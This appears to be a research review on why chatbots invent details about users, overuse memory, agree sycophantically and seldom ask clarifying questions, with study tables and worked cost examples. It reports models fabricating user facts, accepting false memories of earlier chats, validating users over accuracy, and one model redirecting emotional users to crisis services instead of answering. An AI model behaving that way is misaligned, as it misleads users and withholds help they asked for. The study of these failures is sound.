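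With only two users, the totals mean little. The instructions also told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, which encourages long lists. Even so, Sun and colleagues never saw a model drop an inference because the user had contradicted it. Once an invented note is in memory, it appears in later conversations as information about the user, with no sign that the model made it up. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without evidence.

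### Listing what the chatbot does not know

Litvak and Liu's *The Severance Problem* (2026) reports a July test of whether giving a model some facts about a person leads it to invent others.

They wrote profiles of ten fictional people aged 22 to 67 and 30 requests for advice, which ranged from what to have for dinner to how to stop taking antidepressants. Five models answered every request for every person, giving 300 replies per model under each set of instructions. In the memory condition, the model received a short summary of the person's name, age, gender, situation, life stage and roles, with a line about their health. GPT-5.2, given the full profile, then judged the replies. It recorded a fabrication if a reply stated a concrete personal fact that contradicted the profile or the question, or that the model couldn't plausibly have inferred. This measure is much narrower than the one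 in MirageBench because it allows plausible inferences.

The remedy tested was a list of unknowns with six headings: the person's body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life. Known facts go under the relevant heading, and gaps are marked "unknown". The model is then instructed to consider both what it knows and what it doesn't, to name an unknown briefly, and to ask about it if it matters.

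The table shows the percentage of replies with a fabricated detail, and the usefulness score from 1 to 5 with memory alone and with memory plus the list.

| Model | No memory | Memory | Memory and list | Usefulness, memory | Usefulness, memory and list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.72 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.15 | 2.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 3.54 | 3.29 |
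| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.94 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.83 | 3.60 |

Fabrication rose from at most 1% of replies without memory to between 3.7% and 11.7% with it. Adding the list reduced the rate to between 1.7% and 4.0%. Qwen3-235B fabricated in 35 of 300 replies with memory alone and in 12 with the list.

Litvak and Liu think that a few personal facts lead a model to behave as if it knows the person. In support of this, all five models pointed out fewer missing facts when they had memory than when they had none. But some of the rise in errors about the user probably happens simply because memory gives a model both a reason to personalize its advice and the facts to do so. Without memory, a model writes general advice, which contains few personal details to get wrong.

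The fabrication rate did not rise steadily as the model received more information. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4 and five of the profiles, the rate rose from 0.7% to 4.7% when the model had a quarter of the available information, but was 3.3% when it had all of it. These rates reflect only a few fabrications, since each condition had 150 replies and 0.7% is a single reply.

The size of the effect depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same replies, it was stricter throughout, finding fabrications in 8% to 11% of replies without memory, 12% to 19% with memory, and 6% to 15% with memory and the list. Memory still led every model to fabricate more and the list still reduced fabrications for every model, but the increase with memory was less striking because the rate without it was no longer close to zero. By the first judge's count, the improvement from the list was clear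 for three models but too small to be certain for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 4. Four of the five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

It is also unclear which part of the remedy works. The prompt with memory alone told the model to use what it knew to personalise its advice. The prompt with the list told it to think about what it didn't know, and to "Optimize for the real person's long-term wellbeing". Litvak and Liu say that they never instructed the model to behave more safely, but that sentence comes close. When they replaced the list's six headings with neutral labels such as "SLOT_1", the number of missing facts Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 per reply, compared with 2.6 without any list. Such labels can hardly have told the model what to ask about, so the closing instruction may account for much of the effect. They don't report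 a test without that instruction, and they ran these trials without memory, where there was almost no fabrication to reduce.

Usefulness fell by about 0.2 points on average, mostly because of replies that asked a question before giving advice. Some of those questions were clearly worthwhile. Amara, a fictional 28-year-old user who occasionally feels tightness in her chest, asks how to start training for a marathon. With memory alone, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended the training as a way to relieve stress and never mentioned her chest. With the list, it brought up the chest symptom and her budget before recommending a plan.

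Litvak and Liu also had another model answer the questions from the person's profile, and Claude Sonnet 4 then gave its advice again. Its usefulness score with memory and the list rose from 3.57 to 3.67, while its score with memory alone fell from 3.72 to 3.61. One round of questions therefore made up for the usefulness lost by adding the list. This is close to a best case, because the other model always answered if the profile had the information, while a real user may ignore the question or give up.

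Litvak and Liu point out that a company could use a list of what a chatbot doesn't know about someone to collect more personal information, and they recommend asking for explicit consent. When someone asks what to have for dinner, a chatbot that suggests a meal would be better than one that works through their health, debts and inner life.

### True facts in the wrong place

The list reduces invention, but it doesn't show a model when not to use a true fact, and models are bad at judging this. Feng and colleagues gave four models one stored preference and one request at a time, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, play a supporting role or dominate the reply. When the right answer was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time. DeepSeek V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the instructions told them to judge whether the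 preference applied.

Feng and colleagues also tested a remedy based on their formula. The model first considers how a user with a given intent would have phrased the request, and only then decides which memories to use. This fixed about 80% of a set of bad replies from a commercial assistant, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how models use memories rather than in the memories themselves.

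A stored fact can also go out of date. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who first insists on online-only options and later prefers a mix of online and in-person. A chatbot that keeps recommending only online options is relying on a preference the user really stated but has since changed.

Liu and colleagues mainly studied whether AI judges notice such errors. This matters because both MirageBench and the Severance study relied on AI judges. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 caught 86% to 91% of replies that used an unsupported inference about the user, but only 61% to 77% of those that used outdated information. They also wrongly flagged 11% to 25% of the good replies. Invented facts seem to be among the easier errors for AI judges to spot, which is some reassurance about the figures above.

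In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on questions unrelated to what the system remembered about the user. They scored replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for leaving out irrelevant personal details. GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. The near-perfect score is expected, because a model without memory has no personal details to bring up, but 38 is still poor. Part of the problem was that the memory systems returned stored notes even when none was relevant. Over the whole test, which also covered repetition and excessive agreement, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

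*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built a larger benchmark from the activity of real social media users and found that adding a memory system increased this kind of overuse in some models and reduced it in others. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues had expected an "over-personalization tax", meaning that models which get better at using personal information also overuse it more, but their results suggest that the tax is not inevitable.

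Hu and colleagues also asked models questions that wrongly assumed the user had told them something before. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 out of 100 for resisting these false memories without a memory system, and 14 to 17 with one. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 68 without a memory system to between 22 and 27 with one. Copilot seems to have shown the same weakness when it accepted a user's account of an earlier chat and apologized for the lost $130.

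A user who gets an unexpected personal remark can't reliably find out where it came from by asking the chatbot, which may well agree that they mentioned it last week even if they didn't. Checking the stored notes is more reliable, where the product allows it. Claude's users can edit or delete what it remembers and choose whether its memory includes sensitive topics, as Bonifacic explains in *How to edit Claude's memory* (2026).

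## Why models fill the gaps

Chatbots usually answer ambiguous questions even when they can tell the questions are ambiguous, and they may agree that an earlier conversation happened when they have no record of it. Some evidence supports four explanations, which concern how models learn to continue text, how raters score replies, how people talk to each other, and how developers train for warmth and caution. All four could be true at once, but each depends on several linked claims, some of which researchers have tested far better than others.

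### Continuing the text

The simplest explanation begins with pretraining.

1. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the way that similar texts usually continue.
2. In ordinary writing, details usually follow a vague opening.
3. Later training turns the model into an assistant without removing this habit.
4. So when a message leaves something out, the model tends to supply it.

The claim about pretraining only describes how pretraining works. The claim about ordinary writing seems right, though it is based more on common experience than on measurement. For example, a letter that opens with "I resigned today" normally goes on to say what the writer resigned from and why.

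It is less certain that the habit survives later training. It can, since Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered three hyphens with a whole document, but a one-line system prompt about the chat setting stopped this. An ordinary chatbot conversation gives the model plenty of signs that it is in a chat, so the habit may have much less influence when someone types "resigned" there.

A better test is to give the same input to a model before and after its later training. If a behaviour comes from pretraining, the earlier version should already show it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran this test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have had only pretraining, to the finished releases. Each version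 answered multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". The suggested answer was often wrong.

Counting changed answers would miss much of the effect, so Yao and colleagues also measured how far the line moved the model:

gap = log P(the model's own answer) − log P(the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

In an invented example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and answer B 10%. The user's remark changes these to 60% and 30%. The gap between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities falls from 2.08 to 0.69, so the remark's push toward B is 1.39. The model still answers correctly, but its preference for the right answer over B has fallen from 8:1 to 2:1.

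Every base model already gave weight to what the user asserted, and gave more to a professor's claims than to those of a source described as unreliable. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, but every later version abandoned more of them than its base model had. So models seem to start trusting users' claims during pretraining and become more willing to back down later.

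This is relevant to the user who told Copilot that its wrong answer had cost them $130, since Copilot both believed the story and apologised. But the study used multiple-choice questions and models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The user in the study also made an explicit claim that the model could defer to. Yao and colleagues did not test cases where the model invents details the user never mentioned, such as months of trouble with a manager. Researchers could test this with the same method by sending one-word messages to each version of a model and counting the unsupported statements about the user.

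### Raters who see only one reply

Another explanation puts the cause in preference training.

1. Preference training moves a model towards the replies that raters prefer.
2. Raters usually compare possible next replies without seeing how the conversation would go on.
3. Judged that way, a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question.
4. So preference training teaches models to guess instead of asking.

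Zhang, Knox and Choi offered this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (October 2024). They had noticed that GPT-4 and Gemini each answered a question about "football" as though the word had only one meaning.

The bias could arise if, for example, ten raters read "Who played Annie?" and six have the 1982 film in mind, three the 2014 film and one the 1999 version. One candidate reply names the actress from 1982, and the other asks which version the user means. The six choose the name because it gives them the answer they wanted, while the clarifying question gives them none. The other four may prefer the question, but a dataset that keeps only the majority's choice records that naming the actress was better. The raters also don't rate the next turn, when the question would have helped.

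Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed letting each rater answer the clarifying question and see the model's next response before judging. In the example, answering immediately satisfies six of the ten raters. Asking first satisfies all ten if the model then names the right actress every time, but only five if it is right half the time, which makes the immediate answer better. Their method also favors the immediate answer in a tie, because a question requires an extra turn from the user.

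Their experiment supports only part of the argument. With simulated users, three small models scored 4 to 6 points higher out of 100 when their training took the next turn into account than when it used a scoring model built on single-turn ratings. But the training in this comparison only ranked questions against each other, so the result shows that single-turn ratings are poor at picking out useful questions, not that they favour answers over questions. *TO-GATE*, a 2025 method for training on whole sequences of questions and answers, also relied on simulated conversations.

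*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) provides more direct evidence from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of replies rated by GPT-4 that is widely used in preference training. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Some of the rejected questions may have been bad, but a model trained on these ratings would still learn that replies containing questions are more likely to be rejected.

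The study also found that preference training reduced how often models did things like ask for clarification, whatever the base model or training method. It found no evidence that supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example replies, changed how closely models matched people in this respect. The models were open ones from 2023, but this result comes closest to showing that preference training itself discourages asking.

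Raters also have to judge replies to unclear messages without knowing what the user needed. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and alertness may look fine to a rater but be unacceptable for a user with a health condition. The researchers tested the effect of giving raters the missing context as follow-up questions and answers, such as whether the user had high blood pressure.

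With no context, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the raters and the models had the context, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. When only the raters had it, they still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%, so the reversal came at least partly from better replies. Automated raters were easier to sway. Giving them the context reversed their preferences in all three pairs of models without any change in the replies, though one of the original leads was tiny.

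Context also made raters 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to justify their choice by surface qualities such as style, length or tone. A rater who judges by style will probably favour a polished answer over a one-line clarifying question, though Malaviya and colleagues did not include such questions among the replies. The finding about automated raters may matter more in practice, because developers use them to produce large numbers of ratings.

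The raters' preference is also partly reasonable. Most people who send "resigned" to a chatbot may well want a definition, and raters are right to mark down a needless question. Single-turn ratings mislead mainly when users mean different things by the same message and a wrong guess does harm.

The argument better explains why models don't ask clarifying questions than why they don't state which interpretation they chose. Adding "in the 1982 film" to an answer takes four words and no extra turn, so a rater can see its full value immediately. But a rater who was already thinking of that film gains nothing from the phrase, and one who doesn't know the question could refer to other films may not see the point of it. *Knowing but Not Showing* suggests more generally that models learn to hide ambiguity they recognise when revealing it earns no reward, but doesn't test this.

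### Habits from human conversation

When a friend asks "did I mess up?", a kind reply often comes before an honest one. Cheng and colleagues think models carry this habit over to people who wanted something else. Their explanation can be set out like this:

1. People who take a personal problem to another person often want comfort or approval.
2. Models learn from conversations between people, so they assume that users want the same.
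3. What a model assumes about the user shapes its reply.
4. People want more information and less comfort from a chatbot than from a person.
5. So models comfort and approve of users who mainly wanted information.

In their April 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues first asked models for three weighted assumptions about each user, as in the Ganesha example. The messages included requests for personal advice, accounts of conflicts, and posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the writer was in the wrong. For comparison, they also used trivia questions, questions containing myths about cancer, and ordinary chatbot conversations.

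On the three personal sets, "validation" appeared in 26% of the assumptions. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, in 12% to 16% of the answers on average across models. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When someone asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o weighted annoyance at the signs at 0.5, wanting justification at 0.3 and resentment of social rules at 0.2.

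Ordinary messages produced very different assumptions, in which the most common phrases mainly concerned creative writing. For a short, misspelt question about the deadline for a research degree in Hong Kong, one small model's top assumption, at 0.6, was that the user was a student or helping one. Models don't infer a need for validation from every message, and the sets of personal messages came from research on sycophancy, where such assumptions were likely to appear.

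The researchers then had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as how far the user was seeking emotional support, validation, information or objectivity. These scores let them look for traces of the assumptions inside the models. As a model reads a message, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. Cheng and colleagues averaged these lists over the message and trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a score from the numbers:

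predicted score = v · h + b

Here h is the averaged list, v is the list of weights the probe learns, and b is a constant. The probes for emotional support worked best. In the larger of two Llama models, they accounted for 91% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers added "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the opposite instruction to a message, the outputs of nearly all the probes shifted in the expected direction.

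A probe also supplies a way to change the reply. While the model was writing, the researchers added a multiple of v to its internal numbers:

steered h = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Another model then rated the replies from 1 to 5 for three kinds of social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, being indirect, and accepting a flawed premise.

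Emotional validation rose as the researchers strengthened assumptions such as "this user wants emotional support" or "this user is right", though three probes did not show this clearly. Validation fell as they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help, and this held for every probe. Most of the correlations were above 0.89 in absolute value. With only nine settings of α, such correlations show that the ratings moved steadily in one direction, but not that they moved far. The model also accepted flawed premises slightly less often when it assumed that the user wanted information or practical help.

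The researchers had predicted that assuming a user wanted objectivity would make a model less sycophantic, but it made replies more indirect, with more hedging and vaguer suggestions. They suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated and therefore blunter. A model may also treat objectivity as a reason not to take sides, which would be little help to someone who wants to know whether they were wrong.

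Steering the assumptions lowered the overall quality of replies less than steering sycophancy directly did, which is some evidence that the assumptions matter. It doesn't prove that the model holds a single internal belief about the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may have found another cause of the behaviour, or language features that correlate with it. Asking models to state their assumptions could also make their later replies more sycophantic, so the measurement could change the behaviour being studied. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

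The researchers ran a survey to test whether people want something different from AI than from other people. Some participants imagined asking an AI system a question and said what kind of support they would mainly expect. Others judged what the person asking was mainly seeking in an ordinary human setting. Both groups chose between information, esteem support (such as validation or encouragement) and emotional support. The table shows how often they chose esteem or emotional support.

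| Questions | From a person | From an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements written to seek validation indirectly | 94% | 58% |
| Posts from "Am I the Asshole?" | 68% | 54% |

The difference is clear, but a majority still expected comfort or validation from the AI. The survey therefore suggests that models should reassure less often, but it doesn't show that reassurance is a mistake by default. These figures combine two of the three options, though, so information may still have been the most common single choice for an AI.

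The two groups also answered different questions. A person might hope for comfort from a chatbot but expect little, so what people expect may not match what they want. A further test avoided part of this problem by asking annotators to infer the writer's intent from either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They again saw more demand for information and practical help when the message was described as sent to an AI.

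The least tested claim is that models learned their assumptions from human conversation. Cheng and colleagues did not compare models trained on different conversations or check whether base models make the same assumptions. Their results fit the claim, but preference training could have produced the same assumptions if raters liked comforting replies.

### Warmth and caution

The last explanation concerns what developers add on purpose.

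1. Developers train chatbots to be warm and to respond carefully to distress.
2. The examples or rewards they use favour comfort even when the user has expressed no distress.
3. The model learns to comfort people generally.
4. So calm users get reassurance they did not need.

Developers have pursued both aims. OpenAI worked with mental health experts on the ChatGPT update of October 2025. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites OpenAI's goal of an "empathetic" model and Anthropic's of a "warm relationship" with users. Outsiders can't see the training examples these companies use, but researchers who trained models for warmth have made theirs available.

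For their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They instructed GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate the user's feelings, and adopt a tone "suggesting ongoing rapport".

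The conversations included factual and technical questions, and many of the users who asked them had presumably mentioned no feelings. None of them had a friendship with the model. In such conversations, the rewriting instructions encourage the model to assume emotions and come close to encouraging it to invent a backstory. In a related test, the researchers put similar instructions in a system prompt but told the model to validate users' feelings "when they express them". The rewriting instructions lacked that condition.

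Some replies from the trained models seem to invent details about the user, but the models may have been responding to things the user did say. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one apologised for "the mix-up earlier" and thanked the user for the correction. Another, asked about the side effects of a heart drug, referred to everything going on with the user's work and her husband's health. The preprint prints only the original questions, and the researchers often added personal remarks to them. One of these said that the user had already corrected three major mistakes that day, and another that work was overwhelming. The researchers also rewrote the medical questions to be about relatives.

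The researchers did measure accuracy. Across five models, warmth training raised the error rate on factual and medical questions by 7.4 percentage points on average. The study's headline figure of 10 to 30 points is for the harder conditions. Errors rose by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and by 11.9 when the user sounded sad. The effect of sadness varied a good deal, as the preprint's figures for questions without a false belief show.

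| Model | Accuracy lost, plain question | Accuracy lost, sad user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 |

For three of the models, warmth training reduced accuracy much more when the user was sad than when they weren't, but for the other two it reduced accuracy less when the user was sad. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular chatbot will do.

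Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, to check whether any extra training would make them less accurate. Those models stayed about as accurate as before, and one improved. The researchers suggest that warmth may reduce accuracy because kindness and honesty often conflict in human writing, or because raters may reward kindness over accuracy. Either reason would link this explanation to one of the others.

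*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, published in October 2026, disputed the conclusion. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, including a version with the original replies unchanged. Training on that version did about as much damage as training on the warm one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama's score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with both versions. On trivia, Llama and Qwen lost four points more with the warm replies than with the originals, but a DeepSeek model lost nine points fewer.

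The studies may disagree because they compared warm replies with different things. The cold replies were short and direct, and GPT-4o had rewritten them twice, first to add warmth and then to remove it. The originals were unedited ChatGPT answers. Warm replies may be worse training material than terse ones but no worse than old chatbot conversations in general, so it is unclear how much warmth itself reduces accuracy. Neither study counted how often a model attributed a feeling to a user who had expressed none, which is the most important evidence missing for this explanation.

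Shi and colleagues found something close to excessive caution when they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary questions. With the remarks, Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering. This was the released model, before the researchers gave it any warmth training, and their warm version lost only four points. The habit must therefore have come from something other than warmth training, and Llama's safety training is an obvious candidate. These users had expressed an emotion, so the model was overreacting to a real signal.

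Newer models also tend to agree with users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then withheld validation more often when it was warranted. About 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so the problem arises mostly in longer conversations, and the findings apply less to a one-word message in a new chat.

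### Which explanation fits which behaviour

The explanation about raters best fits the cases where models guess without asking. Preference training made models less likely to ask questions, and raters who judge single replies cannot see whether a question would have led to a better answer. Pretraining probably influences which meaning the model picks, since it will usually treat the most common meaning in its training text as the likeliest.

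The strange replies to punctuation and missing text fit the explanation that models continue the text they are given, since the replies followed the exact characters of the message. Raters are very unlikely to have taught a model to answer "see the below —" with a rejection letter from a medical journal.

Continuation is also the best available explanation for invented backstories, though the evidence is indirect. In MirageBench, models fabricated most when a task called for personal details and they had few facts to draw on, as one would expect of a system that completes a description plausibly. Training models to sound like old friends could add false familiarity, but the published examples don't establish this. Accepting a user's account of an earlier chat is a separate behavior. Base models also defer to stated claims, which suggests that this behavior has a root in pretraining.

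Models probably assume emotion for two reasons. If someone describes a quarrel and asks whether they were wrong, a friend might well offer comfort first, so a model that does the same could be following human habits. The other reason is training for warmth or caution that also affects conversations where it doesn't fit. This better explains why a model would tell a calm person asking for information to take a breath, which no friend or polite stranger would do, although no published experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

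## When to ask, when to answer and when to do both

A user opens a new chat and types "interview tomorrow". Most people who send this are probably job candidates, but some will be hiring, applying for a visa or appearing on a podcast. With no other context, a chatbot can reply in five ways.

| Kind of reply | What the chatbot writes |
| --- | --- |
| Silent guess | "Read up on the company and prepare three examples of your work." |
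| Stated assumption | "Assuming you're the candidate for a job: read up on the company and prepare three examples of your work." |
| Several readings, each with its answer | "If you're the candidate, prepare three examples of your work. If you're the interviewer, write your questions tonight and ask everyone the same ones. If it's for a visa, check which documents to bring." |
| Clarifying question | "What's the interview for, and are you asking the questions or answering them?" |
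| Brief neutral reply | "Okay. Send me whatever you'd like to work on." |

The neutral reply suits someone who pressed Enter too early or is about to type more, but it doesn't help someone waiting for tips. None of the five replies mentions nerves or months of preparation, because the message doesn't mention them.

A chatbot can also answer and ask in the same reply, for example by giving advice for a candidate and then asking whether the user is the interviewer. *Knowing but Not Showing* counted such replies as asking and still found very low rates of asking, so models rarely did both.

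### The argument for always asking

Given how often models guess, asking every time looks like the obvious cure. The argument runs as follows:

1. When a message is unclear, the chatbot does not know what the user meant.
2. The user does know, and will say so in reply to a question.
3. Replying takes the user a few seconds, while a wrong answer can waste minutes or do harm.
4. So a chatbot should ask whenever a message is unclear.

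There is good evidence that asking clarifying questions helps. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ambiguous questions from a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. The models could ask up to five questions before answering. K2-V2 almost never asked and found the intended meaning in 39% of conversations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 1.4 questions on average and found it in 84%. The two models differ in other ways, but the gap is so large that the questions probably explain some of it.

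Asking more questions did not keep helping, though. K2-Think V2 asked about four questions per conversation and succeeded 74% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better with 1.2. The third premise is plausible if a chatbot asks one well-chosen question, but much less plausible if it keeps asking until it is certain.

Users often can't give a useful answer to a clarifying question. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test of assistants that research a topic on the web, found that in about two thirds of cases a single clarifying question got no usable information from the simulated user. Questions about the user's region failed 75% to 87% of the time. The simulated user answered "unknown" whenever its hidden goal didn't specify the detail. A real person might have made up a preference on the spot, but the question would still have been about something they hadn't cared about. *Asking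 What Matters*, a study of software tasks, looks for questions that users can realistically answer and whose answers affect whether the task succeeds.

Users may also answer a chatbot's questions badly. When Ta and colleagues made their simulated user vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked nearly twice as many questions (2.0 instead of 1.1) but succeeded less often (67% of the time instead of 71%).

Users sometimes find out what they want by seeing an attempt. Someone who asks for a wedding toast may not know that they want it short and free of jokes until they read a long, funny one. The human builders in the Minecraft dialogues mostly made an attempt first, but doing so doesn't always save time. In one dialogue that Madge and colleagues describe, the architect said "now the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead but had to redo a lot of the work. A model given the same instruction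 asked whether it meant a mirror image.

Asking may also make users check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each reply. Everyone saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief, such as a deadline for installing the lock. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including the ones with errors.

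They accepted an error more often when it concerned a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, a reply could respect the user's wish to have someone else install the lock and still miss the deadline. The replies in this group also fitted people's stated preferences better, which may have reduced their vigilance as much as the questions did. Either way, satisfaction ratings alone would make clarifying questions look safer than they are.

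### A worked example in minutes

The choice between replies depends on how likely the best guess is and how much each mistake costs. Take some invented figures for "interview tomorrow". The best reading, that the user is a job candidate, is 70% likely. A wrong silent answer costs the user two minutes, and a clarifying question costs half a minute. Stating the assumption costs 0.1 minutes of reading and halves the cost of a mistake, because the user notices it sooner. The average costs are then:

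silent guess = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes

clarifying question = 0.5 minutes

stated assumption = 0.1 + (0.3 × 1) = 0.4 minutes

Asking is better than guessing silently, but answering with a stated assumption is better than either. If the other numbers stay the same, asking becomes the best option only when the most likely reading has less than a 60% chance of being right. Above 90%, guessing silently is best, because mistakes are so rare that even a few words of explanation aren't worth reading.

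Suppose the chatbot can act on a user's accounts, and the user, who has two Friday bookings, writes "cancel the Friday booking". The best guess is still 70% likely to be right, but cancelling the wrong booking would mean 20 minutes on the phone.

| Reply | Average cost if a mistake costs 2 minutes | Average cost if a mistake costs 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent guess | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Stated assumption | 0.4 | 3.1 |
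| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking is now far better, and it remains the best choice until the probability of the most likely reading reaches 96%. The figure of 3.1 minutes for stating an assumption is probably too low, since telling the user which booking the chatbot has just cancelled may not halve the time lost to a wrong guess.

These sums assume that a question always works. If two thirds of questions yield nothing, as in *Clarify-Then-Search*, and the chatbot then guesses silently, asking about the interview takes 0.5 + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.9 minutes on average, longer than guessing straight away.

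The usefulness of a list of possible readings depends mostly on its length. If the list covers what 95% of users meant and takes an extra quarter of a minute to read, the average user loses 0.25 + (0.05 × 2) = 0.35 minutes, slightly less than with a stated assumption. If it takes an extra minute to read, the average loss is 1.1 minutes, the most of any option.

*CLARA* (2026) describes a tool for questioning cancer genomics data in plain language. In a test with loosely worded questions, the tool caught every ambiguity that would have changed a result, but it also interrupted 13 queries whose results the ambiguity would not have changed. A rival system interrupted far less often but missed one such result-changing ambiguity. For exploratory research, an extra question may be better than a percentage silently calculated from the wrong group of patients. In a busy interface, users who are interrupted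 too often may start ignoring the questions.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a similar calculation into training:

reward = accuracy − (α × questions asked) − (β × words in the answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, with α points deducted for each question and β points for each word. A question is worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than α points. Listing several readings is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than β times the number of added words. β should be high on a phone screen or in a spoken conversation.

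The researchers had Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, converse with a simulated user under different penalties, stated in the prompt, and trained it on the conversations that scored best. As the penalty for questions, α, rose from 0 to 20, the share of conversations in which the model asked a question fell from 55% to 18%. Stating the penalties without this training worked poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for questions rose (24% to 50%), though Gemini 3 Flash asked less often (34% to 22%).

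They also forced the untrained Gemma model to ask a clarifying question every time. On questions about financial documents, this raised its accuracy from 52 to 63 when the question was ambiguous but lowered it from 72 to 69 when the question was clear. The extra questions also take up the user's time.

### Training a model to list the readings

If the possible readings are few and the answers short, a chatbot can give them all. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. In one of their examples, about a passage on the history of Silesia, the user follows a question about Bohemia's rule with "What other state ruled it?" The answer could be Greater Moravia, which came before Bohemia; the early Polish state, which came after; or the Holy Roman Empire in the 14th century. A clarifying question might not help, because a user who hasn't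 read the passage can't say which century they mean.

The model gives up to five answers, each with the interpretation behind it, and earns a reward that depends on whether the question was ambiguous:

reward on an ambiguous question = valid answers found ÷ valid answers that exist

reward on a clear question = correct answers given ÷ all answers given

Naming two of the three states earns a reward of 2/3. Giving two answers to a clear question, only one of them right, earns 1/2. For answers in ordinary prose, the reward counts partial matches in wording. The training data only has to contain the valid answers, not written interpretations, and these answers often exist already where annotators disagreed.

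Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, separately on two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains conversations about a passage, like the one on Silesia. Ambrosia contains requests for database queries, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. They then tested the model trained on Ambrosia on a third dataset, AmbiQT, without further training. The table compares their results with those of Qwen3 4B given only instructions, Qwen3 4B trained to imitate correct outputs, and a much larger model given instructions. All figures are percentages.

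| Model | All valid answers found, Abg-CoQA | All valid answers found, Ambrosia | All valid answers found, AmbiQT | Answers that were correct on clear questions, Abg-CoQA | Answers that were correct on clear questions, Ambrosia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 40.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 | 70.6 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 45.5 | 18.3 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 57.8 |
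| Qwen3 4B, two-part reward | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 | 40.7 | 74.7 |

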